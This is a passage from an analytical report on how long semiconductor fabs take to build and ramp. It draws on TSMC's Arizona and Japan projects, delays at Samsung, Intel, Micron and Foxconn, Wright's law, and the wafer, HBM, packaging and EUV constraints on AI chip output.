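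The evidence from Intel is suggestive but limited. Terwiesch and Xu compare the last Intel process that didn't follow the policy with a later one that did. Yields dropped when the earlier process moved into a volume fab, while the later one's yields continued along the development fab's curve. But the study compares only two ramps, from different technology generations, and the Intel Foundation helped to fund it. Most of Intel's competitors knew about the policy and preferred to keep changing their processes. The policy also had a drawback. One equipment vendor remarked that Intel was using some of the oldest machines in the business.

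TSMC now does something similar on a larger scale. It began mass production of its 2nm process in late 2025, and five 2nm fabs were due to start ramping up production in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) describes these fabs as sharing recipes, tools and methods of managing yield. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the Numbers* (2026) reports TSMC's claim that defects are falling faster than they did at 3nm, the previous generation.

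Nenni (2026), in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*, adds that TSMC expects first-year output at 2nm to be 45 percent higher than at 3nm, and that yields at its overseas fabs, including Arizona's, are comparable to those in Taiwan. The overseas yields are better evidence that TSMC can copy a process from one fab to another, since first-year output could be higher because more fabs opened at once, even if none of them ramped faster.

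Copying a fab doesn't transfer everything, because some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed the process, as Hatch and Mowery note. A company that has no working fab to copy must learn the whole process itself unless it can license one from another firm, so forecasters should allow it a longer ramp than TSMC or Intel would need.

### How long a ramp lasts

In April 2026 Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Focus Taiwan instead reported him as saying that it takes one to two more years after construction "to begin mass production". If construction starts in January 2027, the first version means that production begins in 2029 or 2030 and the ramp ends between 2030 and 2032. Under the second, mass production doesn't begin until some time between 2030 and 2032. The first version is safer because it comes from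 Nenni, who quotes Wei directly. Wei was talking about Terafab, whose owners include a TSMC customer that could become a competitor, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty.

TSMC's data on defects are consistent with a ramp of one to two years. The company's chart covers several process generations from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after, and defects fall significantly as production grows. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the defect densities, so readers can't calculate the yields.

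In a 1995 simulation, when processes were simpler, Hoxie and colleagues assumed that an aggressive ramp to 20,000 wafer starts per month would take 9 months and a conservative one 24 months. There seems to be no public record of ramp times comparable to VerWey's record of construction times, so Wei's "one to two years" is an informed industry estimate, not a base rate. Adding Wei's range to VerWey's 30-month average for American fabs of the 2010s gives 42 to 54 months from the start of construction to full output.

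The path to full output also depends on the product. The table below shows a hypothetical 18-month ramp to 20,000 wafer starts per month. Wafer starts rise in a straight line while defects fall at a steady percentage rate from 0.3 to 0.1 per cm². Each entry is a share of the final monthly rate.

| Months into the ramp | Wafer starts | Phone chips (1 cm²) | AI chips (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 30% | 14% |
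| 12 | 67% | 64% | 47% |
| 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A third of the way through the ramp to full output, the fab starts a third of its planned wafers but gets only a seventh of its planned AI chips from them. Those chips also reach customers up to six months after the wafers enter the fab. Scaling down the full-capacity figure in proportion to wafer starts will therefore overestimate early AI chip supply.

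### Wright's law

Wright's law describes learning across a whole product or industry. In 1936 Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time cumulative output, the total number made so far, doubled. If C₀ is the starting cost and r is that fraction, then after n doublings

cost = C₀(1 − r)ⁿ

*Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls r the learning rate. If r is 20 percent, a product that starts at $100 costs about $51 after three doublings.

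The measured rates vary widely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) fits the law to 51 products and technologies. The table converts some of its estimates into percentages and months.

| Product | Fall in cost per doubling (r) | Months for cumulative output to double | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 45% | 14 | 39% |
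| DRAM (memory chips) | 38% | 13 | 36% |
| Solar panels | 23% | 26 | 11% |
| Laser diodes | 17% | 10 | 25% |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 90 | 2% |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 23 | 4% |

The columns don't match exactly because Lafond and colleagues estimated the trends separately. Much of their data is prices rather than costs, and the declines also reflect research, larger factories and cheaper inputs. Some extreme results are hardly believable, such as a learning rate of 83 percent for milk. Lafond and colleagues attribute that figure to their correction for output from before the data began. The correction is very large for products whose production grows slowly.

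Wright's law relates cost to cumulative output, not to calendar time. Laser diodes had a lower learning rate than solar panels, but their cost fell more than twice as fast per year because their cumulative output doubled every 10 months, compared with every 26 months for solar panels. The law can't predict when a factory will open or how fast its output will grow, so a forecaster has to estimate output first. At a learning rate of 20 percent, cost halves after about 3.1 doublings. That takes 19 months if cumulative output doubles every six months, and more than nine years if it doubles every three years.

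Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on past data and found that, even for forecasting cost, it was only slightly more accurate than assuming that cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Cumulative output had usually grown so smoothly that both methods predicted nearly the same costs. If output suddenly surged, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost than the simpler method. But lower prices may explain part of the historical relationship between output and cost, by increasing demand and therefore output. The tests also favored Wright's law by using the true figures for later output, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

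## What the American record of bringing production back shows

Reshoring means moving production back to a country where it has shrunk or disappeared. In the US Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC*, President Biden said that the US share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from nearly 40 percent to close to 10 percent, and that the country made none of the most advanced chips. Since 2020 several companies have announced large American fabs with target dates, so forecasters can compare the plans with what happened. Most of these fabs are behind their original schedules, often because the company was waiting for subsidies or customers.

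### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

In May 2020, TSMC announced a fab in Arizona that would process 20,000 wafers a month (TSMC, 2020). It planned to spend about $12 billion on the fab by 2029, with construction starting in 2021 and production in 2024. TSMC later added a second fab, and the table shows how each fab's target date moved.

| When | What happened | First fab due | Second fab due |
|---|---|---|---|
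| May 2020 | TSMC announces the first fab | 2024 | – |
| April 2021 | Construction starts | 2024 | – |
| December 2022 | Tool-in ceremony; TSMC announces the second fab | 2024 | 2026 |
| July 2023 | TSMC reports a shortage of skilled installers | 2025 | 2026 |
| January 2024 | TSMC links the second fab to subsidies and demand | First half of 2025 | 2027 or 2028 |
| April 2024 | TSMC agrees preliminary subsidy terms and adds a third fab | First half of 2025 | 2028 |
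| Late 2024 | The first fab starts volume production | Producing | 2028 |
| April 2025 | TSMC breaks ground on the third fab | Producing | 2028 |
| January 2026 | TSMC brings the second fab forward | Producing | Second half of 2027 |
| October 2026 | TSMC is installing machines in the second fab | Producing | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 4 December 2026 | TSMC breaks ground on the fifth phase | Producing | Third quarter of 2027 |

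The first fab met its original target of starting production in 2024, despite its reputation for being late. The building was complete in 2022, according to *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans* (Shilov, 2022), and the first machines arrived that December. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that too few workers had the expertise to install equipment in a fab. TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan to train them and postponed the start of production to 2025. But the fab started volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

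Early in 2024, TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) called the Arizona fab a year late. That matched the schedule at the time, but the fab beat its revised date. The 2020 announcement gave a target year but no month, so the actual delay was at most 11 months and may have been zero.

The project was still slow by historical standards. It took 42 to 44 months from the start of construction to volume production, compared with VerWey's average of 30 months for American fabs of the 2010s. The tool-in ceremony came about 20 months after construction began, and volume production followed 22 to 24 months later. A Nikkei report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) says qualifying and ramping a line can take up to a year once the tools are installed.

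The ceremony is a poor starting point for measuring installation, however. TSMC unveiled six machines there (TSMC, 2022), and seven months later Liu said the company was only then entering the critical phase of installation. The same announcement mentions more than 10,000 construction workers, so TSMC evidently had trouble finding people who could connect the machines, not people to put up the building.

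Like Nenni, the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes the fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan, but it gives no figures outsiders could check. Full output has taken longer. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 20 months after volume production began, the fab was still ramping up but had started contributing to profits. That is consistent with the one to two years Wei allows for a ramp.

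### Why the second fab's date kept moving

TSMC said in December 2022 that it had started building a second fab, which would make 3nm chips from 2026. In January 2024 Liu moved the date to 2027 or 2028. Contractors were already building the shell, but TSMC had not settled which process to put in it. According to a transcript published by Insider Monkey, Liu said the choice depended partly on how much the US government would pay. He also said that what TSMC installs in an overseas fab is "a decision of customers' demand in that area at that timing."

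Liu had a reason to emphasise subsidies, because TSMC was negotiating one. In April 2024 the Department of Commerce offered the company up to $6.6 billion in grants and about $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act. The government finalised the award that November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). TSMC also planned to claim a tax credit of up to 25 percent of its qualifying investment. On a $65 billion project, the credit could be worth up to $16 billion, more than twice the grant.

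The production date stayed at 2028 after the government agreed to pay the subsidy, which suggests that the unsettled subsidy was not the main obstacle. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) gives 2028 as the previous plan. TSMC moved the date earlier only in January 2026, when Wei said that American customers wanted chips sooner. By October the company was installing machines and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its previous schedule, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

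This sequence suggests that demand mattered more than the subsidy, but other factors may have affected the dates. In April 2024 TSMC also added its newer 2nm process to the plan for the second fab, which could have justified a later date. Political pressure may have contributed to the speed-up. Taiwan was seeking lower American tariffs in January 2026, and Focus Taiwan cites a New York Times report that TSMC would commit to at least five Arizona fabs as part of those talks.

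The new date is 4 to 17 months earlier than 2028, depending on which month of 2028 TSMC meant, but still 7 to 20 months later than the original promise of 2026. A forecaster would therefore count the second fab as ahead of schedule if the record starts in January 2026, but late if it starts in December 2022.

TSMC had good commercial reasons to wait. It expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. Waiting is also fairly cheap while a fab is only a shell, because about three-quarters of the spending can come after the building is finished, based on cost figures from Exyte's Blaschitz. A company that waits may also be able to install a better process than it first planned. Liu gave the example of a TSMC fab in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, which the company planned for 28nm or 7nm chips and later switched to 2nm.

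### Ten fabs, one in production

TSMC's Arizona pledge grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the programme now includes 10 fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. One of those fabs was in volume production at the end of 2026.

The later fabs mostly have no public dates, so a forecaster can't treat TSMC's $265 billion pledge as a schedule. When an analyst asked for a timetable on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei replied that it "will depend on the market situation". At the groundbreaking for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026, Wei joked about adding another $100 billion, and President Trump then repeatedly gave the total as $365 billion. The company confirmed that the figure was still $265 billion and said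 it had no timeline for reaching it, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*.

Some reports also count the same fab twice. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) describes the third fab as part of the extra $100 billion that TSMC pledged in 2025. But the Department of Commerce had already included it in TSMC's $65 billion plan in 2024, when the company promised to build it before the end of the decade.

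The third fab has a partial schedule. TSMC broke ground in April 2025 and, according to Chen, will start moving in machines in September 2027. TSMC's transcript gives 2026 as the start of installation at the second fab, though Focus Taiwan reports that date for the third. In January 2026, the company was applying for permits for the fourth fab and its first Arizona packaging plant, and by July it was preparing the fourth fab's site.

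A tax deadline may also explain the December groundbreaking. The tax law Congress passed in 2025 raised the chip credit to 35 percent but still limited it to projects that start construction before 2027. A company that wants the credit has a reason to break ground by then, even if it intends to buy the machines much later. This doesn't show that TSMC plans to wait, but it makes the groundbreaking weaker evidence of an early opening.

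TSMC may repeat the pattern in Texas. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that the company has sent teams to study sites there. Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday* reports that TSMC has told Texas officials a property tax reduction would determine whether it builds a planned $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County. A company may hold back a commitment while it negotiates, even when demand is very strong.

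### The same company in Japan

TSMC built a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, over much the same period. Construction started in April 2022, and the plant opened on 24 February 2024. Volume production began in late 2024, as TSMC had projected in July 2023. That was 30 to 32 months after construction started, about a year less than the first Arizona fab took.

Japan's faster construction crews may explain some of the gap, but the Kumamoto fab also uses 12nm to 28nm processes, which are older and simpler than Arizona's 4nm process. It also had committed customers from the start, since Sony and the car-parts maker Denso own part of the business. The Japanese government approved its subsidy in June 2022, about seven months after TSMC announced the plant. In Arizona, the final CHIPS Act award came 54 months after the announcement, partly because the act became law only in August 2022.

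TSMC's second Kumamoto fab has been less predictable. In January 2024 Liu expected it to use a process of 7nm or older if TSMC built it. Two years later construction had begun, but Wei said the technology and schedule would depend on customers and market conditions. In October 2026 he announced that the fab would make 3nm chips from 2028. Even in Japan, where construction is fast and the first Kumamoto fab stayed on schedule, the second had to wait for TSMC to decide what customers wanted.

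### Samsung, Intel and Micron

Three other chipmakers announced major American fabs between November 2021 and October 2022. The last column of the table gives a later date for each fab and when the company gave that date, since any of these dates may have changed again.

| Fab | Announced | Original plan | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | Operating in the second half of 2024 | 2026 (given July 2025) |
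| Intel, Ohio, first fab | January 2022 | Production in 2025 | 2030 or 2031 (given February 2025) |
| Micron, Idaho, first fab | September 2022 | Cleanroom opening in stages from 2025, with output growing later in the decade | First wafers in mid-2027 (given December 2025) |
| Micron, New York, first fab | October 2022 | Construction from 2024, with output growing later in the decade | Output in 2030 (given December 2025) |

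In early 2024 TrendForce attributed Samsung's delay to the company not having received a CHIPS Act subsidy. The government finalised an award of up to $4.7 billion that December, but Nikkei reported in July 2025 that Samsung had put off completing the fab because it still lacked a large customer. Later that month Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, and it then said the fab would start operating in 2026. As with TSMC's second fab, a customer seems to have mattered more than the subsidy.

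Intel's delay is the longest of the group. By February 2024 the Ohio date had slipped from 2025 to the end of 2026, according to TrendForce. A year later Intel moved the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031 and the second's to 2032. It said it was matching construction to demand and could speed up if customers wanted more. In July 2025 it said it would slow construction further. These later delays came despite an award of up to $7.9 billion in November 2024 for projects in four states, including Ohio.

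Intel could hardly afford to keep building, although nothing physical prevented it. The company lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and had few outside customers for its most advanced processes, so calling its delay simply a choice would be misleading.

Micron, which makes memory chips, has two projects that show how whether a project counts as late depends on the wording of the promise. Its Idaho plan tied growth in output to demand over the second half of the decade, so first wafers in mid-2027 would not be late. The cleanroom date was firmer, but a cleanroom can open long before it produces anything. In December 2025, as demand for memory rose, Micron moved the Idaho fab's first wafers from the second half of 2027 to the middle of the year.

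In New York, Micron planned to start construction in 2024 but broke ground in January 2026. The site needed a full environmental impact statement, which agencies did not complete until late 2025. This is the clearest case of permits delaying one of these fabs. But Micron also decided in 2025 to build a second fab in Idaho before the first one in New York, so permits may not account for the whole delay. The government's award of about $6.2 billion covered both states.

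### The factory that never came

All of these fabs may still open, but Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, did not build the factory it had announced for Wisconsin. In July 2017 Foxconn said it would spend $10 billion on a plant making large display panels and employ up to 13,000 people. The state offered about $2.85 billion in tax credits, and President Trump attended the groundbreaking in June 2018.

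Foxconn put up several buildings but never made the panels there. In April 2021 it signed a new agreement with Wisconsin to invest $672 million and create 1,454 jobs, in return for up to $80 million in credits. That was 93 percent less investment and 89 percent fewer jobs than in the original agreement. Microsoft later bought much of the surrounding land for data centres.

This plant has no opening date, so a study of construction times would leave it out, just as VerWey's averages leave out cancelled fabs. Foxconn held a groundbreaking, so waiting for one before trusting the announcement would not have helped. Equipment orders and signed customers would have been better evidence that the company intended to produce panels.

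Foxconn's project shows that a large subsidy offer doesn't guarantee a factory, but we can't estimate how often chip fabs are cancelled from a single display-panel project. Wisconsin protected itself partly by making the credits depend on jobs and investment. The CHIPS Act awards also depend on milestones, which limits what taxpayers lose if a company stops but doesn't force it to continue.

### What caused the delays

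The table sorts the delays by their main cause. The lengths are ranges because most of the original promises gave a year or half-year instead of a month. For the New York fab, the table shows the delay in starting construction.

| Project | Delay against the first promise | Main cause | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 0–11 months | Shortage of skilled installers | – |
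| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 7–20 months | Waiting for customer demand | Subsidy timing, change of process |
| Samsung, Texas | 13–29 months | Lack of customers | Subsidy timing |
| Intel, Ohio | 4–7 years | Weak demand | Intel's losses |
| Micron, New York | 13–24 months | Permits | Priority given to Idaho |
| Foxconn, Wisconsin | Never built as announced | Change of business plan | – |

The longest delays came from weak demand or a lack of customers. Labour problems delayed TSMC's first fab by less than a year, while waiting for demand delayed Intel by several years. A company with money and customers waiting could therefore build faster than the historical delays suggest.

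The sorting relies heavily on companies' own explanations, and they had reasons to favour some over others. A company that wants a subsidy will blame the lack of one, and blaming a shortage of skilled workers is less embarrassing than admitting to bad planning. The sequence of events is better evidence. TSMC and Samsung both reached preliminary subsidy agreements in April 2024 but sped up work on their fabs only after demand improved.

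Subsidies may still have determined whether the companies built in the United States at all. The 2020 announcement described TSMC's first fab as depending on federal and state support. A company might refuse to start a fab without a subsidy, yet wait for customers before installing the machines. In that case, the CHIPS Act could have increased the number of American fabs without making each one open sooner.

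A forecaster can separate construction from waiting with a simple formula:

average time = B + p × W

Here B is the time to build without a deliberate pause, p is the probability of a pause, and W is its average length. Suppose B is 36 months, W is 24 months, and half of companies pause. The average total time is then 36 + 0.5 × 24 = 48 months. For a company with signed customers and enough money, p might be only 0.1, which gives about 38 months. These figures are invented, but they show why a forecaster should know whether a company has customers before applying an average from companies that had none.

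### How fast an urgent builder could go

The second Arizona fab is a partial test, because TSMC sped it up after demand rose. The first machines arrived sometime between July and mid-October 2026, so volume production in the third quarter of 2027 would come 9 to 14 months later, compared with 22 to 24 months for the same stage at the first fab.

Besides stronger demand, the improvement reflects the trained installers TSMC now has in Phoenix and the working fab next door. A company building its first advanced fab in another state would have neither, so its experience might be closer to that of TSMC's first fab. TSMC's second fab also has yet to meet its target date.

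A finished building saves a chipmaker less time than one might expect, even when the company is hurrying. In this favourable case, the building was already complete when TSMC announced the speed-up in January 2026, but volume production was still 18 to 20 months away. The true interval was longer if TSMC made the decision before announcing it, as it may have.

Adding the first fab's 20 months of construction to the second's 9 to 14 months of installation gives an estimate of 29 to 34 months from the start of construction to volume production, assuming no pause. This is close to VerWey's 30-month average, but it is probably optimistic because it combines the better stage from each project.

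The third fab's schedule suggests a longer time. Its machines are due to arrive 29 months after groundbreaking. If installation takes as long as at the second fab, volume production would begin between June and November 2028, or 38 to 43 months after groundbreaking. That would be only slightly faster than the first fab, even though TSMC has described AI demand as extremely robust.

TSMC may also be building the third fab more slowly than it could. According to Observer, it has nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in development around the world, 13 of them in Taiwan. It has to divide its experienced staff among all these plants. A company that put all its resources into a single fab might move faster, although it would lack TSMC's experience.

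The Arizona record suggests that an experienced chipmaker with urgent demand would take roughly 29 to 43 months to go from groundbreaking to volume production. A project such as Intel's could finish years sooner if the company did not choose to wait, but it would still take longer than the 19 months Exyte reports for Taiwan. Ramping up to full output would then take another one to two years.

### How earlier forecasts of a return did

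Forecasts of a broad American manufacturing revival have a poor record. In 2011 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) predicted that rising Chinese wages would make many goods about as cheap to produce in the United States as in China by around 2015. It expected the change to help create 2 to 3 million American jobs by 2020, including jobs outside factories. In 2012 it raised the estimate to between 2.5 and 5 million, counting the effect of higher exports.

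American manufacturing employment grew by only about 1.1 million between mid-2011 and the end of 2019, from 11.7 million to 12.8 million, and some of that growth was ordinary recovery from the 2008 recession. The figure isn't conclusive by itself because it leaves out the supporting jobs that BCG included. But the country's trade deficit in manufactured goods also grew over the decade, and a large return of production should have helped to reduce it.

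BCG correctly predicted that Chinese wages would rise quickly, but it wrongly expected companies to move once costs were similar. A factory in China already had suppliers, trained workers and a working production line, and its owner would have to pay to replace them all if it moved. Some companies moved to other low-wage countries instead. Similar costs are a reason to expect some new investment, but forecasters can't use them to predict when it will happen.

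In May 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association and BCG projected that the American share of world capacity for advanced logic chips (processors made at less than 10nm) would rise from zero in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032. A month earlier, the Department of Commerce had forecast that the United States would make about 20 percent of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030. It is too early to check either forecast, but the projects they were based on have already changed.

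Intel's first Ohio fab has since been delayed to 2030 or 2031, which leaves little or no time for it to reach full output by 2032. Meanwhile, TSMC's Arizona plan has grown from three fabs to ten. The 28 percent projection could therefore be accurate even though its assumptions about individual companies were wrong.

A rough calculation shows what meeting the forecast would take. According to the City of Phoenix, about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and beyond will be in Arizona once the announced fabs are complete. The Department of Commerce said in 2024 that TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips. If TSMC kept a 90 percent share, its Arizona fabs would have about 27 percent (0.3 × 0.9) of the world's capacity at 2nm and beyond. Samsung and Intel could then supply the rest of what the forecast requires. But the calculation covers only these newest processes,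 while the forecast includes everything below 10nm, much of which TSMC already makes in Taiwan.

The timing is harder. TSMC's first fab took 42 months to reach volume production. If a new fab takes as long and then needs another 12 months to ramp up, it has to break ground by June 2028 to reach full output by the end of 2032. If the ramp-up takes 24 months, the deadline is June 2027. TSMC had broken ground on its fifth phase by December 2026, so to finish all ten fabs in time it would have to start the other five within the following 18 months, even with the faster ramp-up. TSMC could instead meet the target with fewer fabs if they were large or if capacity elsewhere grew slowly.

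The 2030 forecast leaves even less time, because on the schedule above only TSMC's first three Arizona fabs are likely to be at or near full output by the end of that year. Reaching 20 percent would depend heavily on Samsung's fab in Taylor, Intel's existing site in Arizona, and how much TSMC adds in Taiwan by then. TSMC is building 13 plants there, so the American share can stay flat even while American output rises.

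## Why AI chip output does not simply follow the number of fabs

A country can open a new fab without producing more AI chips, because each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as well as processed wafers. HBM is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two in one module. Makers of both processors and memory depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. AI chip output can also grow for a while without any new fab if chipmakers give AI customers the wafers that phone makers used to get.

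### The scarcest input

Suppose one month's supplies contain enough wafers for 1.2 million accelerators, enough packaging for 1.1 million and enough memory for 1 million. Output is then 1 million, because the scarcest input sets it:

accelerators = the smallest of W/w, H/h and P/p

W, H and P are the monthly supplies of wafers, memory and packaging, and the lowercase letters are the amounts one accelerator uses. A fab that doubles W adds no accelerators until memory makers increase H. Lithography machines aren't in the formula because making accelerators doesn't use them up, but the machines limit how fast W and H can grow.

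The input that most limits AI chip output has kept changing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and memory became the bottleneck later in 2025. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) argues that 3nm wafers are now among the tightest limits, with memory next. A forecast made in early 2025 from packaging capacity alone would have missed the shift to memory within a year.

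Wafers and packaging also enter production at different times. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Extra packaging can therefore raise output about two months sooner than extra wafers.

### Leading-edge wafers

Epoch estimates the world supply of 3nm to 5nm wafers for chips shipped in 2025 at 3.2–3.5 million. TSMC makes about 90 percent of them, mostly in Taiwan. Its 3nm process first earned revenue in 2023. Capacity for that process rose from around 130,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 160,000–175,000 by the second quarter, according to a Taiwanese press report relayed by TrendForce (2026). Capacity for the newer 2nm process is growing faster from a lower base. TrendForce reports 30,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, with nearly 100,000 expected by the end of 2026.

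TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target level. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Wei said the company would make an exception for 3nm because of AI demand. A new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, followed by 3nm output from the second fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto. TSMC is also converting 5nm tools to 3nm production. A forecaster who relied on the company's past practice would have expected 3nm capacity to level off.

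The Tainan date is only 9 to 14 months after Wei's statement, while Taiwanese fabs of the 2010s in VerWey's data took about 21 months from the start of construction to production. TSMC had presumably begun the work before Wei's statement, so the date is poor evidence that anyone can build a fab in a year.

Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC has run out of cleanroom space, so it can't just install more tools and won't be able to meet demand in full for two years. They trace the shortage to TSMC's earlier caution. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Given how long fabs take to build, TSMC would have had to start in 2023 or 2024 to have much more capacity now.

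### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make almost all HBM. SK hynix and Samsung are Korean, and Micron is American but makes its HBM mostly in Asia. The table shows how many wafers a month each devotes to HBM.

| Company | Earlier capacity | Latest or planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 170,000 (start of 2026) | 250,000 (end of 2026) |
| SK hynix | – | about 165,000 (mid-2026) |
| Micron | 40,000–50,000 (2025) | up to 100,000–110,000 (end of 2026) |

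Lee (2026) gives the Samsung figures in *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand*, and 권 (2026) gives Micron's in *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다*. Tech Times' *SK hynix DRAM Capacity Roadmap Revealed* (2026) reports the SK hynix figure, which is 30 percent of the company's total capacity for DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built.

Wafer capacity is only a rough guide to how much HBM reaches customers. Samsung and SK hynix have similar capacity on these figures, but Counterpoint Research gives SK hynix 58 percent of the HBM market and Samsung 21 percent, according to MForum.ru's *SK Hynix намерена удвоить мощности производства на кремниевых пластинах* (2026). An analyst quoted by Lee expects the number of HBM bits Samsung ships to triple in 2026 while its wafer capacity rises by 47 percent. If he is right, Samsung will ship about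 twice as many bits per wafer of capacity, through some mix of denser chips, better yields and fuller use of its lines.

Micron estimates that the global market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Some of the supply for American chip designers had previously gone to Chinese customers, who bought heavily until US export controls cut them off at the end of 2024.

New memory fabs take two to three years to build. Samsung broke ground on its P5 fab in Pyeongtaek in November 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. SK hynix is building a fab in Yongin with six cleanrooms, each with capacity for 60,000 wafers a month. It will start installing machines in the first cleanroom in February 2027, three months earlier than planned, and wants all six running by the first half of 2030. The cleanrooms are scheduled six months apart, so the first would have to be running in the second half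 of 2027, 5 to 10 months after installation begins. The schedule leaves no slack between phases, and people in the industry told the Korean publication The Elec that a delay in one type of machine could stall a whole phase.

Even if SK hynix's plan works, the added capacity is modest compared with the growth in AI. The company intends to go from about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month to 1 million by 2030 or 2031, an increase of about 14 percent a year. It can increase HBM output faster by shifting wafers from ordinary memory, and analysts expect HBM to use nearly 40 percent of its wafers by 2027. SK hynix itself warns that faster construction will not be enough to meet demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Bank of America thinks the capacity SK hynix actually adds by 2028 may be only a sixth of what it planned (TechNews, 2026, *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？*).

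### Advanced packaging

Most leading accelerators use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them with much denser wiring than an ordinary package allows.

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but Epoch estimates from industry reports that it was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Borecraft gives a growth rate of 80 percent a year through 2027, which would bring capacity to about 126,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026.

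Packaging can grow this fast partly because its wiring is coarser than a processor's and its production lines can go into converted buildings. In August 2024 TSMC bought a former display-panel factory in Tainan. Borecraft expects the factory to pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, which would be more than TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024.

Buyers can also have some of the work done by the packaging companies ASE and Amkor, and Google and Amazon have begun to use a rival method from Intel. Chiam and colleagues describe packaging supply as tight but easing, and add that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its 3nm wafers can fill. Slower growth in TSMC's CoWoS capacity would therefore not prove that packaging is hard to expand.

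### Lithography machines

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. It sold roughly 45 to 55 a year between 2023 and 2025, with no clear upward trend. Chip output can still grow when sales are flat. The machines last for many years, so each year's sales add to the number in use, and newer models print more wafers per hour.

The number of wafers a machine can support depends on the process:

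wafer starts per machine = layers printed per month ÷ EUV layers per wafer

The same EUV machines can process more wafers if a change in the manufacturing process reduces the number of EUV layers per wafer. The second version of TSMC's 3nm process, for example, uses far fewer EUV layers than the first. As an illustration, if a machine prints 100,000 layers a month and a processor needs 20 EUV layers, the machine supports 5,000 wafer starts a month, and a fab with 60,000 monthly starts needs 12 machines. If a memory chip needs 5 layers, the same fab needs only 3 machines.

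Chipmakers usually have to order EUV machines at least a year ahead. SK hynix has placed an $8 billion order with ASML, according to Techzine's *SK Hynix to double wafer capacity amid AI memory shortage*. If SK hynix spent it all on EUV machines, at roughly $220 million each, it would get about 36. That is most of ASML's EUV output in a recent year, though ASML may deliver them over several years. Epoch mentions reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's EUV machines. Even with more money, ASML may not be able to make more machines quickly, because it depends on specialised suppliers, above all Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors.

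### Taking wafers from phones

While fabs are under construction, AI chip designers can get more wafers by outbidding other customers. If a node stays at 100,000 wafers a month and AI's share rises from 10 to 40 percent, the node's AI chip output quadruples without a new fab. After that, taking every remaining wafer would multiply output by only 2.5. In general, reallocating wafers can multiply a node's AI chip output by at most 1 divided by AI's current share.

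| AI's share of the node | Largest further increase without new capacity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times |
| 12% | 8.3 times |
| 40% | 2.5 times |
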